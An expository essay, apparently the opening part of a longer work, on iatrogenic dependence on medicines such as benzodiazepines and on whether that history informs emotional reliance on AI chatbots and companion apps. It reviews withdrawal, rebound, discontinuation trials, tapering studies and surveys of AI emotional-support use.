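# Lessons from iatrogenic medication dependence for reliance on emotionally supportive AI

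## Drug dependence and emotional reliance on AI: the basic concepts

Some medicines help at first and then become hard to stop, even for people who take them exactly as directed. Doctors call harm caused by medical treatment iatrogenic. Iatrogenic dependence is well documented for four groups of medicines: benzodiazepines (sedatives for anxiety and sleeplessness), antidepressants, opioid painkillers, and a mixed group of acid suppressants and headache drugs. Doctors took years to see the problem in each group.

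More recently, people have also sought relief by talking to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, or companion apps such as Replika, about loneliness, stress and private troubles, and some find it hard to go without them. It is unclear whether the medical history of drug dependence is a useful guide to this reliance. A chatbot puts no chemical into the body, so part of what pharmacologists know does not apply. Working out whether the rest applies requires fairly precise terms, because everyday speech confuses several conditions that doctors have slowly learned to distinguish.

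### Dependence without addiction

A person can be physically dependent on a drug without being addicted to it. Physical dependence means the body has adapted to the drug, so stopping it causes symptoms, while addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm. For example, a woman might take the same dose of a prescribed sedative every night for three years, never asking for more or running out early. If her pharmacy then has no stock for a week, and within two days she is sweating, shaky and awake all night, she is physically dependent but not addicted. Her case is typical. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction*, a 2026 paper, reports that 98% of benzodiazepine users do not have a use disorder, and warns that even severe withdrawal does not by itself imply addiction.

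Dependence and addiction can each occur without the other. *Drug dependence is not addiction* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) gives the antidepressant paroxetine and the blood-pressure drug clonidine as examples of medicines that cause dependence without craving. Its opposite example is cocaine, which causes severe cravings but little visible physical illness when people quit. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but about 8% or fewer of patients on long-term opioids for pain become addicted.

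Official vocabulary causes part of the confusion. Until 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual called addiction "dependence," and the international codes used in American medical billing still did when Szalavitz and colleagues wrote. They cite a review of 520 veterans' records with opioid-use codes, in which only 57.7% showed clear signs of opioid use disorder. Nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction; those patients were taking long-term opioids for pain.

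Confusing dependence with addiction can also lead doctors to miss dependence, which is probably the more important error in iatrogenic cases. A doctor who thinks only addicts become dependent will not look for dependence in a patient who shows no craving. Lerner and Klein (2019), in *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs*, describe this misunderstanding as widespread and suspect that doctors underestimate dependence most with drugs that nobody abuses.

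### Tolerance, withdrawal, rebound and relapse

Lerner and Klein use benzodiazepines to show how dependence develops. These drugs strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical messenger that quiets brain activity. Over time the brain compensates. Its receptors respond less to GABA, and the excitatory systems that GABA restrains recover their output. The same dose then has less effect, which is called tolerance. If the patient stops taking the drug, these changes persist without the drug to counteract them, causing withdrawal symptoms that are largely the opposite of the drug's original effects. Longer use, higher doses and more potent drugs all make dependence more likely.

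The table illustrates each of the four terms with invented figures for someone who needed 60 minutes to fall asleep before treatment.

| Term | Meaning | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | A weaker effect from the same dose after repeated use | First night on the drug: asleep in 20 minutes. Fourth week, same dose: 40 minutes. |
| Withdrawal | New or intensified symptoms that appear because the drug is reduced or gone | First days after stopping: sweating and tremor, which the patient never had before. They fade over the next weeks. |
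| Rebound | Return of the treated symptom at a higher level than before treatment | First nights after stopping: 90 minutes. Third week: back to 60. |
| Relapse | Return of the original illness | Two months after stopping: still asleep in 20 minutes. Fourth month: 60 minutes again, with no sign of fading. |

Real cases can progress faster than this. Lerner and Klein cite insomnia patients on 1 mg of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine, who lost about 40% of the drug's benefit within seven days and had rebound insomnia when they stopped abruptly. *Review of withdrawal catatonia* reports rebound anxiety and insomnia one to four days after the last dose of a benzodiazepine.

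Withdrawal is harder to tell from relapse in practice than the table suggests, because low mood, anxiety and poor sleep occur in both. *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, lists the usual clues. Withdrawal tends to start within hours or days of a dose cut, and relapse after weeks or months. Dizziness, nausea or electric-shock sensations point to withdrawal, since depression and anxiety rarely cause them. Restarting the drug soon after stopping usually clears withdrawal within days, whereas a relapse takes weeks to improve. None of these clues is decisive, because some withdrawal begins late, and some lasts long enough that, according to *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, clinicians and researchers frequently misdiagnose it as relapse.

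### Dependence and continuing need

A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin becomes dangerously ill, but this doesn't mean that insulin was a mistake. The person had the disease before starting insulin and still has it. This is a continuing need, and Szalavitz and colleagues put blood thinners and HIV drugs in the same class. They argue that needing something to function is not a disorder, but that it becomes a problem when use continues despite harm, or when withdrawal makes it hard to stop a medicine that no longer helps. The woman with the sedative is in the second situation if the sedative has stopped working.

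In principle, withdrawal can be distinguished from relapse by comparing the symptoms after stopping with those the untreated condition would produce. If they match, and last as long as the condition does, the person needed the treatment. If they are worse or of a new kind, and fade while the person stays off the drug, the drug produced them. But after ten years of treatment, nobody knows what the untreated condition looks like, and a patient can easily have both problems at once. *RELEASE (REdressing Long-tErm Antidepressant uSE)*, the protocol of a trial that helps people come off antidepressants, notes that patients and doctors often mistake withdrawal for relapse or for proof that the medicine is still necessary. The person then goes back on the drug because they still seem to need it.

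### How a discontinuation trial works

Deprescribing means reducing or stopping a medicine that may no longer be worth taking, in a planned and supervised way. It usually involves a taper, in which the dose is lowered in steps instead of all at once. Researchers study the effects of stopping through discontinuation trials, in which they randomly assign current users to continue or stop the medicine.

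*A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine and mirtazapine* is the protocol for ANTLER, a British trial of antidepressants. The trial was designed for patients who had taken one of these four drugs for at least nine months and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half would stay on their drug, and the other half would move to an identical placebo after a two-month taper. Neither patients nor researchers would know who was in which group. The main outcome was the time to a new episode of depression over 52 weeks.

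The design's central weakness is that withdrawal symptoms can be counted as relapses. Suppose a drug prevents nothing, and 20 of the 100 people who continue it become depressed again over the year, as do 20 of the 100 who stop. But suppose another 15 in the stopping group have withdrawal symptoms bad enough to cross the threshold on the depression questionnaire. That makes 35 recorded relapses among those who stopped and 20 among those who continued, so the useless drug appears to protect people. Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, acknowledges that an active but ineffective drug can beat placebo because stopping it makes people ill. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* raises the same objection to a real trial, in which patients who had done well on that drug switched to placebo abruptly.

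Researchers disagree about how much this distorts results. *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which half of all relapses came within three months of the switch from antipsychotics to placebo, and interprets this early clustering as a sign of withdrawal. In the ANTLER trial, according to *Antidepressant medication to prevent depression relapse in primary care* (2021), most relapses came 4 to 18 weeks after the taper, when symptoms could reflect either withdrawal or a true relapse.

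Some evidence counts against the view that withdrawal causes relapse after people stop a psychiatric drug. *Trajectories of relapse in randomized placebo-controlled trials of treatment discontinuation* compared the course of depression scores on antidepressants and on placebo, and found no pattern unique to people who had stopped. *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse* (2026) reports that in trials of the antipsychotic paliperidone, relapse depended on how much of the drug's action remained and not detectably on how fast it fell. The paper adds that this does not make abrupt stopping safe. An early cluster of relapses does not seem to show whether withdrawal is the cause, because a drug that protects people would also stop protecting them soon after they stopped taking it. Slower tapers and a separate measure of withdrawal symptoms would help more.

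Another remedy is to avoid the switch by starting some people on the drug and others on placebo, then following those who improve in both groups. *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies* cites a meta-analysis of six-to-eight-month antidepressant trials of this kind, in which the groups did not differ in remission.

Discontinuation trials also vary in what they count as success. *Trials evaluating drug discontinuation* (Kornder, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 of them. The main outcome concerned the original illness in 65% of the trials and the drawbacks of the drug in 20%. No trial formally made both its main outcomes, so a typical result covers only one of them, though a patient deciding whether to stop would want to know about both. At least 40 of the trials followed people for six months or less.

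### Emotional reliance on AI

Emotional reliance here means regular use of an AI for comfort, company or mood regulation that makes going without it difficult. Someone who complains to a chatbot after a bad day, and hardly notices when the service is down, uses AI for emotional support but does not rely on it. The closest medical concept is probably what Lerner and Klein list as psychological dependence, a felt need for a substance either for its good effects or to avoid the bad effects of being without it. Withdrawal is used here by analogy to mean new or intensified distress that appears because the AI is gone or the person uses it less.

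Three further terms come from research on AI companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that show personality, simulated emotion and interest in building a bond with the user. It also borrows from psychology the distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but they can separate, as when a gambler keeps going back to a game that is no longer much fun. Kirk and colleagues found early signs of such a separation in their four-week trial. Displacement is the loss of other activities, skills or relationships because one source of help has taken their place. It can occur without withdrawal, so a person could give up a chatbot without distress and still have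 fewer friends than before.

(Kirk and colleagues use the word "reliance" more narrowly, for wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said. They measure sadness at the end of conversations separately.)

Emotional use of AI is common, though estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), and few used products built for companionship (5%).

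American figures from 2026 look similar, but they rest on a broad definition. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University released in September, counts 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", including people who use a chatbot only to amuse themselves. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or roughly 5% of adult internet users. Rainie and Husser (2026), who led the survey, asked 1,000 people in the group how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Their answers are a closer measure of reliance than any count of users, but they are predictions of how people would feel, and may be wrong.

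Surveys about mental health give different numbers. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* found that 29.3% of 584 adults who already used generative AI had sought emotional support or coping advice from it, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported matching figures from a journal study in November. Euronews (2026) reported a higher figure from an AXA and Ipsos survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries, in which more than six in ten sought mental health advice through AI. All of these figures measure use, and the number of people who would struggle to stop is smaller and much less certain.

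### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a sleeping pill and to a chatbot:

1. What was the first benefit? Most of these treatments did something useful at the start, and the harm of dependence has to be weighed against that.
2. How did dependence arise? Bodily adaptation is one route. A treatment can also come to cause the symptom it treats, or crowd out other ways of coping.
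3. Why did people miss it? Short trials are one possible reason, and the belief that only addicts become dependent is another.
4. What did stopping show? The best evidence is a randomised comparison with people who continued, provided that it separates withdrawal from relapse and from continuing need.
5. What corrected the problem, if anything did? Some corrections, such as forced or rapid dose cuts, have done harm of their own.

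## Benzodiazepines: dependence at normal doses

Benzodiazepines are the clearest case of people becoming dependent on a medicine while taking it exactly as prescribed. The first of these sedatives, chlordiazepoxide, went on sale as Librium in 1960, and diazepam followed soon after as Valium. They were a real improvement on the barbiturates, the older sedatives they replaced. Tyrer (1984), in *Benzodiazepines on Trial*, warned doctors about dependence but still called the drugs excellent for anxiety and sleeplessness, more effective than barbiturates and undoubtedly safer. By the late 1970s they were the most prescribed drugs in the world, according to *The diagnosis and management of benzodiazepine dependence* (Ashton, 2005).

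The medical profession accepted only in the 1980s that ordinary doses of benzodiazepines could cause dependence. The American researcher Leo Hollister had described withdrawal reactions from chlordiazepoxide in 1961, so ignorance does not fully explain the delay.

### How short treatments became long ones

Doctors prescribed benzodiazepines for anxiety, depression, insomnia and the ordinary stresses of life, and some were uneasy about it. Social Audit's *Dependence as an iatrogenic disease*, a critical history of the episode, recounts a 1972 joke by the British doctor Marshall Marinker about a colleague who tells a patient that she is "a case of diazepam" and had better have some anxiety. It also describes the main opposing argument, made by John Marks in 1978, that 20 to 30% of the population had a significant psychiatric problem and general practitioners recognised only about half of these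 cases. This implied that doctors were prescribing too few tranquillisers. Marks had previously run the British subsidiary of Roche, the leading manufacturer of benzodiazepines, and his argument strongly influenced national policy.

Most people who start a benzodiazepine stop soon. *Association between initial benzodiazepine prescribing patterns and time to benzodiazepine discontinuation* examined 1.8 million adults in Ontario who began one between 2013 and 2020, and found that half of the women had stopped within 16 days and half of the men within 19. But so many people start these drugs that even a small share who continue is a large number. In *Is there still a role for benzodiazepines in general practice?*, a 1992 review of the British evidence, King cited a mid-1980s estimate that 10% of patients who started the drugs in general practice were still taking them six months later. He put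 the number of long-term users in the UK at between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

These people often took a sedative for years without anyone having decided that they should. Tyrer complained that doctors issued far too many repeat prescriptions without properly assessing the patient. According to Social Audit, doctors also tended to assume that people stayed on the drugs for years because the drugs worked.

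### How the next dose seemed to prove that the drug worked

Nerve cells carry channels called GABA-A receptors. When GABA binds to one, the channel opens, chloride flows in, and the cell becomes less likely to fire. A benzodiazepine attaches to a separate site on the same receptor and makes GABA open the channel more often, so the person feels calmer or falls asleep.

Ashton describes several ways the receptors adapt to regular doses, though the details are still unclear. The receptors become less able to bind GABA, the drug's binding site loses its connection to the rest of the receptor, and some binding sites move inside the cell. The receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, also seem to become more sensitive.

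The adaptations probably proceed at different speeds in different parts of the brain, which would explain why some effects of the drug fade sooner than others. Ashton reports that the effect on sleep weakens within days or weeks, and the effect on anxiety over a few months. Memory impairment hardly weakens. A long-term user may therefore still have trouble with memory after losing much of the drug's benefit.

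When the dose falls, these adaptations leave the person anxious, shaky and sleepless. Anxiety and sleeplessness are also why most people start taking benzodiazepines.

Suppose a man starts taking lorazepam during a bitter divorce. Two years later the divorce is over, but he still takes a tablet every morning and evening. One weekend he forgets to collect his prescription, and by Sunday he is tense, his heart is pounding and he cannot sleep. On Monday he takes a tablet and soon feels calm. He concludes that he is an anxious person and that lorazepam controls his anxiety. His doctor agrees and renews the prescription. But he would have had the same symptoms and the same relief if his original anxiety had disappeared a year ago and the tablet now only relieved withdrawal.

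Every missed dose seems to give such a patient more evidence that he needs the drug. He could tell the two explanations apart only by staying off it for longer. *Benzodiazepine dependence. A review of the evidence* (1983) gives 5 to 15 days as the usual length of the withdrawal syndrome, so someone who restarts on the second day never finds out how he would have felt in the third week. The same mistake could happen with any treatment, whether or not it acts on GABA, if stopping it brings on the complaint it relieves.

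The cycle can start within weeks. In a small double-blind trial reported in *Rebound anxiety in anxious patients after abrupt withdrawal of benzodiazepine treatment* (1984), researchers gave patients a benzodiazepine for four weeks and then withdrew it either abruptly or gradually. Seven of the 16 patients who stopped abruptly became at least 10% more anxious than they had been before treatment, compared with none of the 14 who stopped gradually.

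Some patients may even get withdrawal symptoms while they are still taking the drug. Onyett's 1989 review, *The benzodiazepine withdrawal syndrome and its management*, described a proposed "problem phase" of long-term use, in which people sleep badly, panic when the next dose is due and become afraid to leave the house. Of 12 patients whom Ashton studied in the 1980s, 11 had developed agoraphobia while on benzodiazepines. In four of them it cleared up with no treatment except stopping the drug, which few doctors would think of trying for such symptoms. These patients had already failed to stop and had been referred to a specialist by their doctors, so the study gives little indication of how common this is.

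King argued that nobody had substantiated the claim that the benefits of benzodiazepines are short-lived, and he cited a postal survey in which 79% of long-term daytime users found their tablets helpful. Some of these people probably did have chronic anxiety that the drug was still treating. But a patient whose tablets only prevented withdrawal would also call them helpful, so the survey can't separate the two groups. Patients can't tell from their own experience which group they are in either, as long as they keep taking the drug.

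### Why these patients did not look addicted

Most people on prescribed benzodiazepines did not fit doctors' idea of a drug-dependent patient in the 1960s and 1970s, which was someone who wanted more and more of the drug and went to some trouble to get it. *Benzodiazepine dependence* describes euphoria and rising doses as very rare with these drugs, although a significant minority of patients became dependent on normal doses. King also found no evidence of the escalation typical of opioids.

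Ashton partly disagreed. In her clinical experience, a considerable proportion of people who took the drugs for sleep gradually increased the dose, and in one clinical study more than a quarter of the patients were taking two benzodiazepines, the second added when the first stopped working. The difference may arise because people who reach a specialist clinic are likely to be those for whom the original dose failed. Even in that study, most patients were not taking a second benzodiazepine.

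A steady dose hid the dependence almost completely. As Tyrer pointed out, this kind of dependence appears mainly when the patient cuts down or stops, which was one reason clinicians were reluctant to call it dependence. A patient who took the same two tablets a day for ten years, caused no trouble and reported feeling well appeared to have been treated successfully.

### Why the official count was so low

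In 1980 the Committee on the Review of Medicines, a British government body, published a systematic review of benzodiazepines, which concluded that their true addiction potential was low. In *The Iatrogenic Tranquilliser Scandal*, Barry Haslam, a campaigner who became dependent on the drugs himself, reproduces an estimate from the review that only 28 people in the UK had become dependent on them between 1960 and 1977. He compares this with more than 300 million prescriptions in England and Wales over the same period.

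Social Audit quotes the committee's estimate as a rate of 5 to 10 cases per million patient-months and traces it to Marks's 1978 work. (A patient-month is one person taking the drug for one month.) But Tyrer cited Marks for a rate of one case per 5 million patient-months, which is 25 to 50 times lower. If each of Haslam's prescriptions lasted about a month, 28 cases would be roughly one per 11 million patient-months, which is closer to Tyrer's figure. Both rates turned out to be far too low.

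At the official rate of 5 to 10 cases per million patient-months, between 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 2,400 people who took a benzodiazepine for three and a half years would become dependent. In 1981 Tyrer and two colleagues published a study of patients who had taken diazepam or lorazepam for that long on average. When these patients stopped, between 27% and 45% had withdrawal symptoms, depending on how strictly one defined a withdrawal reaction, which is at least 600 times the proportion expected from the official rate.

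Hannes Petursson and Malcolm Lader published a second study in the same year. Theirs was double-blind and placebo-controlled, so patients did not know when the active drug had stopped. All of them had withdrawal symptoms, including anxiety, tension, restlessness and disturbed sleep. However, they had all tried and failed to cut down before the study, so the 100% rate does not apply to users in general.

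Part of the gap comes from definitions. Tyrer understood Marks to be counting the classic pattern of drug-seeking and rising doses, which is rare. But Marks's method would also have missed most cases of withdrawal, because it relied on cases that doctors had recognised and reported. The invented figures below show how many cases can go unreported, assuming that 40% of people who try to stop have withdrawal symptoms.

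| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Take the drug for five years (600,000 patient-months in total) | 10,000 |
| Try to stop at some point | 2,000 |
| Have withdrawal symptoms | 800 |
| Stay off the drug long enough to see a doctor about them | 100 |
| Have a doctor who recognises withdrawal | 20 |
| Have a doctor who reports the case | 4 |

Four reports in 600,000 patient-months is about seven per million, which is within the committee's range, even though the real risk on stopping is 40%.

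The largest loss in this example is among the 700 people who go back on their tablets within days. Hollister thought this had happened in reality. After his early research he had expected "a flood of reports" about Librium and Valium, but it never came. At a Roche-sponsored seminar in 1976, he suggested that patients cut the reaction short because they think their old symptoms are returning. As a result, he said, "we rarely see the full-blown picture." If patients did hold out and see a doctor, the doctor was likely to make the same mistake and diagnose a relapse.

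Using patient-months as the denominator made the risk look even lower, because someone who keeps taking a sedative to avoid withdrawal adds twelve patient-months to the total every year without ever being counted as a case. The drug therefore appeared safer the more firmly dependence kept people on it. Social Audit similarly argues that the thousands who suffered badly in withdrawal were a smaller part of the problem than the hundreds of thousands who kept taking the drugs and never went through it.

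The withdrawal studies had a weakness in the opposite direction, because people who expect withdrawal symptoms often get them. Tyrer described a study in which 22% of patients reported symptoms while they believed their dose was falling but it had not changed. Onyett noted that patients with these false reactions described sadness, hostility and an inability to feel, whereas real withdrawal brought poor sleep and a sense that they or the world were unreal. It seemed to Tyrer that symptoms had become more varied and severe over the previous two years, and he suspected that publicity might be the reason.

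The official estimate is still not credible, because expectation can't easily explain seizures, or symptoms in patients who don't know that their drug has stopped. But expectation may explain some symptoms, so 27 to 45% is only a rough range. Tyrer thought that more than half of ordinary long-term users could stop without important symptoms. Marks partly retracted his position in 1983. Within a few years, estimates of the number of dependent people in Britain had risen from a few dozen to between 250,000 and 500,000.

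### The four-week limit and the lawsuits

Patients recognised benzodiazepine dependence before most of their doctors did, and newspapers, broadcasters and lawyers took it up before regulators acted. The psychiatrist Cosmo Hallstrom wrote in 1991 that without the press and the legal profession, dependence would have remained "a medical curio". Social Audit, which quotes him, dates two clear studies to 1981, a public outcry to around 1985, the start of litigation to 1987 and regulatory action to 1988.

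That action was a two-page bulletin to doctors, the Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Benzodiazepines, Dependence and Withdrawal Symptoms* (1988). It restricted the drugs to severe or disabling anxiety, for "two to four weeks only", and to equally severe insomnia. The committee told doctors not to use them for mild anxiety, to keep the dose as low as possible, and always to taper. It also warned that withdrawal symptoms could follow normal doses taken for short periods, and were sometimes hard to distinguish from the original illness.

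The committee cited no trial to support a limit of four weeks in particular. Four years earlier Tyrer had written that a course of several weeks was unlikely to cause dependence but that nobody knew how long was safe, and the rebound trial had found problems when patients stopped abruptly after exactly four weeks. The limit is probably best understood as a cautious judgement. Its clear advantage is that it makes the doctor reconsider the prescription before years have gone by.

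The effect of the advice is hard to judge because British prescriptions were already falling. They peaked at almost 31 million in 1979 and were 16% lower by 1985, three years before the bulletin. By 1990 they had fallen to just over 18 million. King attributed the decline mainly to fewer new prescriptions, which left a core of long-term users in general practice. This is roughly what one would expect, since limiting new courses of treatment does not help someone who has already taken the drug for ten years.

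The 1980 review had also recommended short-term use, noting little convincing evidence that benzodiazepines had any effect on anxiety after four months. Social Audit found no evidence that the review affected prescribing. The review's advice was sensible, but it also estimated that only 28 people had ever become dependent, and a doctor who believed that estimate had little reason to prescribe differently.

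By March 1992 about 14,000 patients, represented by more than 1,800 firms of solicitors, were suing the main manufacturers. King called it the largest personal injury group action yet brought in the British courts. The patients claimed that the companies had failed to warn doctors about dependence, and they sought compensation for dependence and withdrawal symptoms. Some also sued 117 general practitioners and 50 health authorities. The action against the manufacturers never reached a verdict because its public legal aid ended, so no court decided what the companies had known or when.

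American regulators moved much later. The Food and Drug Administration warned in 2016 about combining benzodiazepines with opioids, as Maust, Petzold and colleagues (2023) recount in *Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy*. In 2020 the agency required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, for the whole class, covering physical dependence and withdrawal as well as abuse and addiction. The requirement came 32 years after the British bulletin and almost 60 after Hollister's paper.

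Long-term use has continued in both countries. Haslam wrote in 2018 that nearly a million people in England were long-term users. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that half of the Americans who received benzodiazepine tablets in 2018 got them for two months or longer.

### What happens when long-term users try to stop

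Stopping benzodiazepines abruptly can cause seizures, so researchers normally taper the dose. *Long-term therapeutic use of benzodiazepines. II. Effects of gradual taper* (1990) reports a trial in which 63 dependent patients cut their dose by 25% a week and could slow down if they found it too hard. Of these patients, 90% had a withdrawal reaction, though rarely a severe one. Even so, 32% of those on long-acting drugs and 42% of those on short-acting drugs did not manage to stop. The second half of the taper was the hardest.

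Patients in general practice often find withdrawal easier. Ashton describes a study of 192 older people who took benzodiazepines for sleep and came off them over eight or nine weeks, with placebo tablets to disguise the change. Six months later, 80% were still off the drugs. Their memory and reaction times had improved. They also slept no worse than a comparison group who had kept taking the drugs, which suggests the tablets had no longer been helping them sleep.

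Simple advice is enough for some patients. In a general-practice study of 191 mainly elderly users, patients received a letter with little more than advice to try cutting down by half a tablet every few weeks, and many significantly reduced their dose or stopped. The best-known test of this idea is EMPOWER, a Canadian trial reported in *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education* (Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2014). The trial recruited 303 people aged 65 to 95 through 30 pharmacies around Montreal. On average they had taken a benzodiazepine for about ten years, and nearly half had already tried to stop.

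The researchers assigned whole pharmacies at random, so that neighbours who used the same one would not share information between the two groups. Customers of 15 pharmacies received an eight-page booklet by post, and customers of the other 15 received it six months later. The booklet had a quiz about the risks of the drugs, the story of someone who had stopped, and other ways to deal with insomnia and anxiety. It also had a 21-week taper drawn as rows of whole, half and quarter tablets, and asked readers to talk to their doctor or pharmacist before starting it.

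After six months, according to pharmacy records, 27% of the people who got the booklet had stopped taking benzodiazepines, compared with 5% of those who didn't. A further 11% of the booklet group had cut their dose. This is a very large effect for something that costs about as much as a stamp. Two American teams have since tried to repeat the result.

| Study | Participants | Stopped with the materials | Stopped without them |
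|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 303 older adults in Quebec, by 6 months | 27% (40 of 148) | 5% (7 of 155) |
| *Implementation of an intervention* | 599 US primary care patients, by 9 months, not randomised | 26% (81 of 308) | 17% (49 of 291) |
| Humphreys and colleagues | 161 US veterans' clinic patients, by 6 months | 12% (10 of 82) | 3% (2 of 79) |

In the non-randomised study, *Implementation of an intervention aimed at deprescribing benzodiazepines*, patients of 22 doctors received the booklet with a letter from their doctor, and patients of four other doctors did not. The share of recipients who stopped was almost the same as in Quebec, but more of the comparison patients stopped than in Quebec, so the apparent benefit was less than half as large. One likely reason is that patients needed only 60 days' supply in the previous six months to enter the study, so many were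 probably not long-term users by the Quebec study's definition and would have stopped anyway.

*Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a website version of the booklet for military veterans that calculated a taper schedule from each person's dose. This trial did randomise its patients, and again more people stopped with the materials than without. Only 12 people stopped in the whole trial, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The odds of stopping with the materials could have been anywhere from slightly higher to 25 times higher. Taking the two American studies together, it seems reasonable to expect about ten extra people to stop for every hundred who receive the materials.

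Unlike the Canadian team, Humphreys and colleagues also measured whether patients felt better or worse afterwards. Anxiety, sleep and quality of life changed by about the same amount in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but only 10 of the 82 people with access to the website had stopped, so even a large change in those ten would hardly have affected the group's average.

Psychological treatment seems to help further, at least for older people. *Long-term persistence of withdrawal of temazepam, zopiclone, and zolpidem in older adults* cites meta-analyses in which a supervised taper combined with psychotherapy was the most effective way to get older adults off these drugs. King described a small early example with 20 elderly volunteers, half of whom had four hour-long sessions at home with a psychologist. Two of those ten went back to taking a tablet every night, compared with eight of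 the ten who had no sessions. Patients who have learned another way to cope with a bad night presumably need the tablet less.

Onyett found, however, that in controlled studies, groups for managing anxiety had no significant advantage over much briefer help. Most studies of older adults have followed people for three months or less after they stopped, which is too short to show whether they stay off the drug. The longer studies that King reviewed suggest that at least half stay off it for five years, with occasional lapses. In one of these studies, 25% of those who had stayed off had moderate or marked anxiety at follow-up, compared with 35% of those who had not. This counts against the fear that most people will be worse without the drug, but it doesn't show that stopping reduces anxiety, because people who manage to stop may have been less anxious to begin with.

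### People who never start a taper

Success rates for benzodiazepine withdrawal can be misleading because they often leave out people who refuse to try. Ashton gives a rate of 70 to 80% for motivated patients with good support, but also reports that up to half of long-term users decline to join withdrawal studies or drop out. King described a trial in which a practice nurse offered older patients counselling and relaxation training. Only 46% agreed to cut down, and 41% of those stopped completely. This means about 19% of all the patients offered help stopped, compared with 10% of those who received no offer.

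In EMPOWER, 52 of the 123 people interviewed afterwards had not tried to taper. The most common reason, given by 17 of them, was that their doctor or pharmacist had discouraged it. Thirteen were afraid of withdrawal, and 12 were not worried about taking the drug. Several said their doctor saw no point in a taper because the drug did not seem to be harming them. This was in the early 2010s, some thirty years after the studies that established dependence, and some doctors still saw no reason to intervene when a patient took a steady dose and had no complaints.

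Sometimes that may be the right decision. Of the 71 people in EMPOWER who tried to taper, 42% had withdrawal symptoms such as rebound insomnia or anxiety, although none reported a complication that put them in hospital. Five of the 40 people who stopped had switched to another sedating drug. King and Onyett both warned that patients who stop under pressure may turn to alcohol or other drugs that are worse for them. Tyrer advised in 1984 that the response to dependence should be "probation and reassessment, not punishment".

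### Deaths after discontinuation

Until recently, the main worry about stopping was that patients would feel terrible. Maust and colleagues raised a more serious worry about deaths. They used American insurance records from 2013 to 2019 to study 353,576 adults who had taken a benzodiazepine at a stable dose for at least a year. The study was not randomised, so they used statistical weights to make those who stopped resemble those who continued in age, dose, diagnoses and other medicines. They then compared deaths in the two groups over the following year, expecting fewer among those who stopped.

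Among patients who had not recently taken opioids, 5.5% of those who stopped benzodiazepines died within the year, compared with 3.5% of those who continued. Among patients who had taken opioids, the figures were 6.3% and 3.9%. People who stopped also went to emergency departments more often, and slightly more of them had overdoses or suicidal thoughts. If stopping caused the additional deaths, it caused about one for every 48 people who stopped. Studies of people who stopped long-term opioids have also not shown the expected reduction in harm.

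But it is far from certain that stopping was the cause. Doctors may be more likely to withdraw a sedative from frail or declining patients, who are more likely to die whatever they take. The researchers adjusted for health during the year before follow-up began, but patients could stop at any time in the next six months, and the records may not reflect an illness that developed before they stopped. Before adjustment, those who stopped already had slightly more physical illness and more often had a history of alcohol or opioid problems.

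The pattern of harms also gives some reason to doubt that withdrawal caused the deaths. If withdrawal were killing people mainly through overdose or suicide, non-fatal overdoses and suicide attempts should also have clearly increased. Among patients without recent opioids, each rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, while deaths rose by 2.1 points. That looks more like hidden illness than withdrawal. But the records did not include causes of death, and seizures, falls or heavy drinking after stopping could all have contributed.

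Because of how Maust and colleagues defined stopping, their study also can't show that slow, voluntary tapers are dangerous. Patients counted as having stopped once they went 31 days in a row without a prescription to cover them. This groups a patient who finished a careful taper of a few months with one whose new doctor refused to renew the tablets. Patients also had to stop within six months of their year at a stable dose, so anyone on a slower taper counted as having continued.

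The trials can't show that stopping is safe. None of the EMPOWER participants who completed the follow-up interview reported an adverse event that required a hospital stay, and another trial with 542 participants recorded only two adverse events. But trials of this size would probably miss a two-percentage-point difference in death rates, and the people who join them are willing to try stopping. Someone who loses a prescription against their will may fare much worse. A randomised trial that forced people to stop would be unethical, so this uncertainty will probably remain for some time.

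The 2025 guideline from ten American medical and professional societies, which Maust co-wrote, is correspondingly cautious. Brunner and colleagues recommend tapering when the drug's risks outweigh its benefits, which they think is true of most patients aged 65 or over. They advise doctors never to stop the drug abruptly in someone who is likely to be dependent. Doctors should generally begin with cuts of 5 to 10% every two to four weeks, offer psychological treatment alongside, and slow or pause the taper if significant symptoms appear. If each cut is a share of the starting dose, this takes 20 to 80 weeks, whereas patients in the 1990 trial were supposed to finish in four. Staying on a lower dose can also be an acceptable outcome.

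Most of this advice is based on expert consensus. Only three of the recommendations are supported by studies, ten in total, which Brunner and colleagues rate as low-quality evidence. More than sixty years after Librium went on sale, there is good evidence that people become dependent on these drugs at normal doses, but very little on how quickly to taper the dose.

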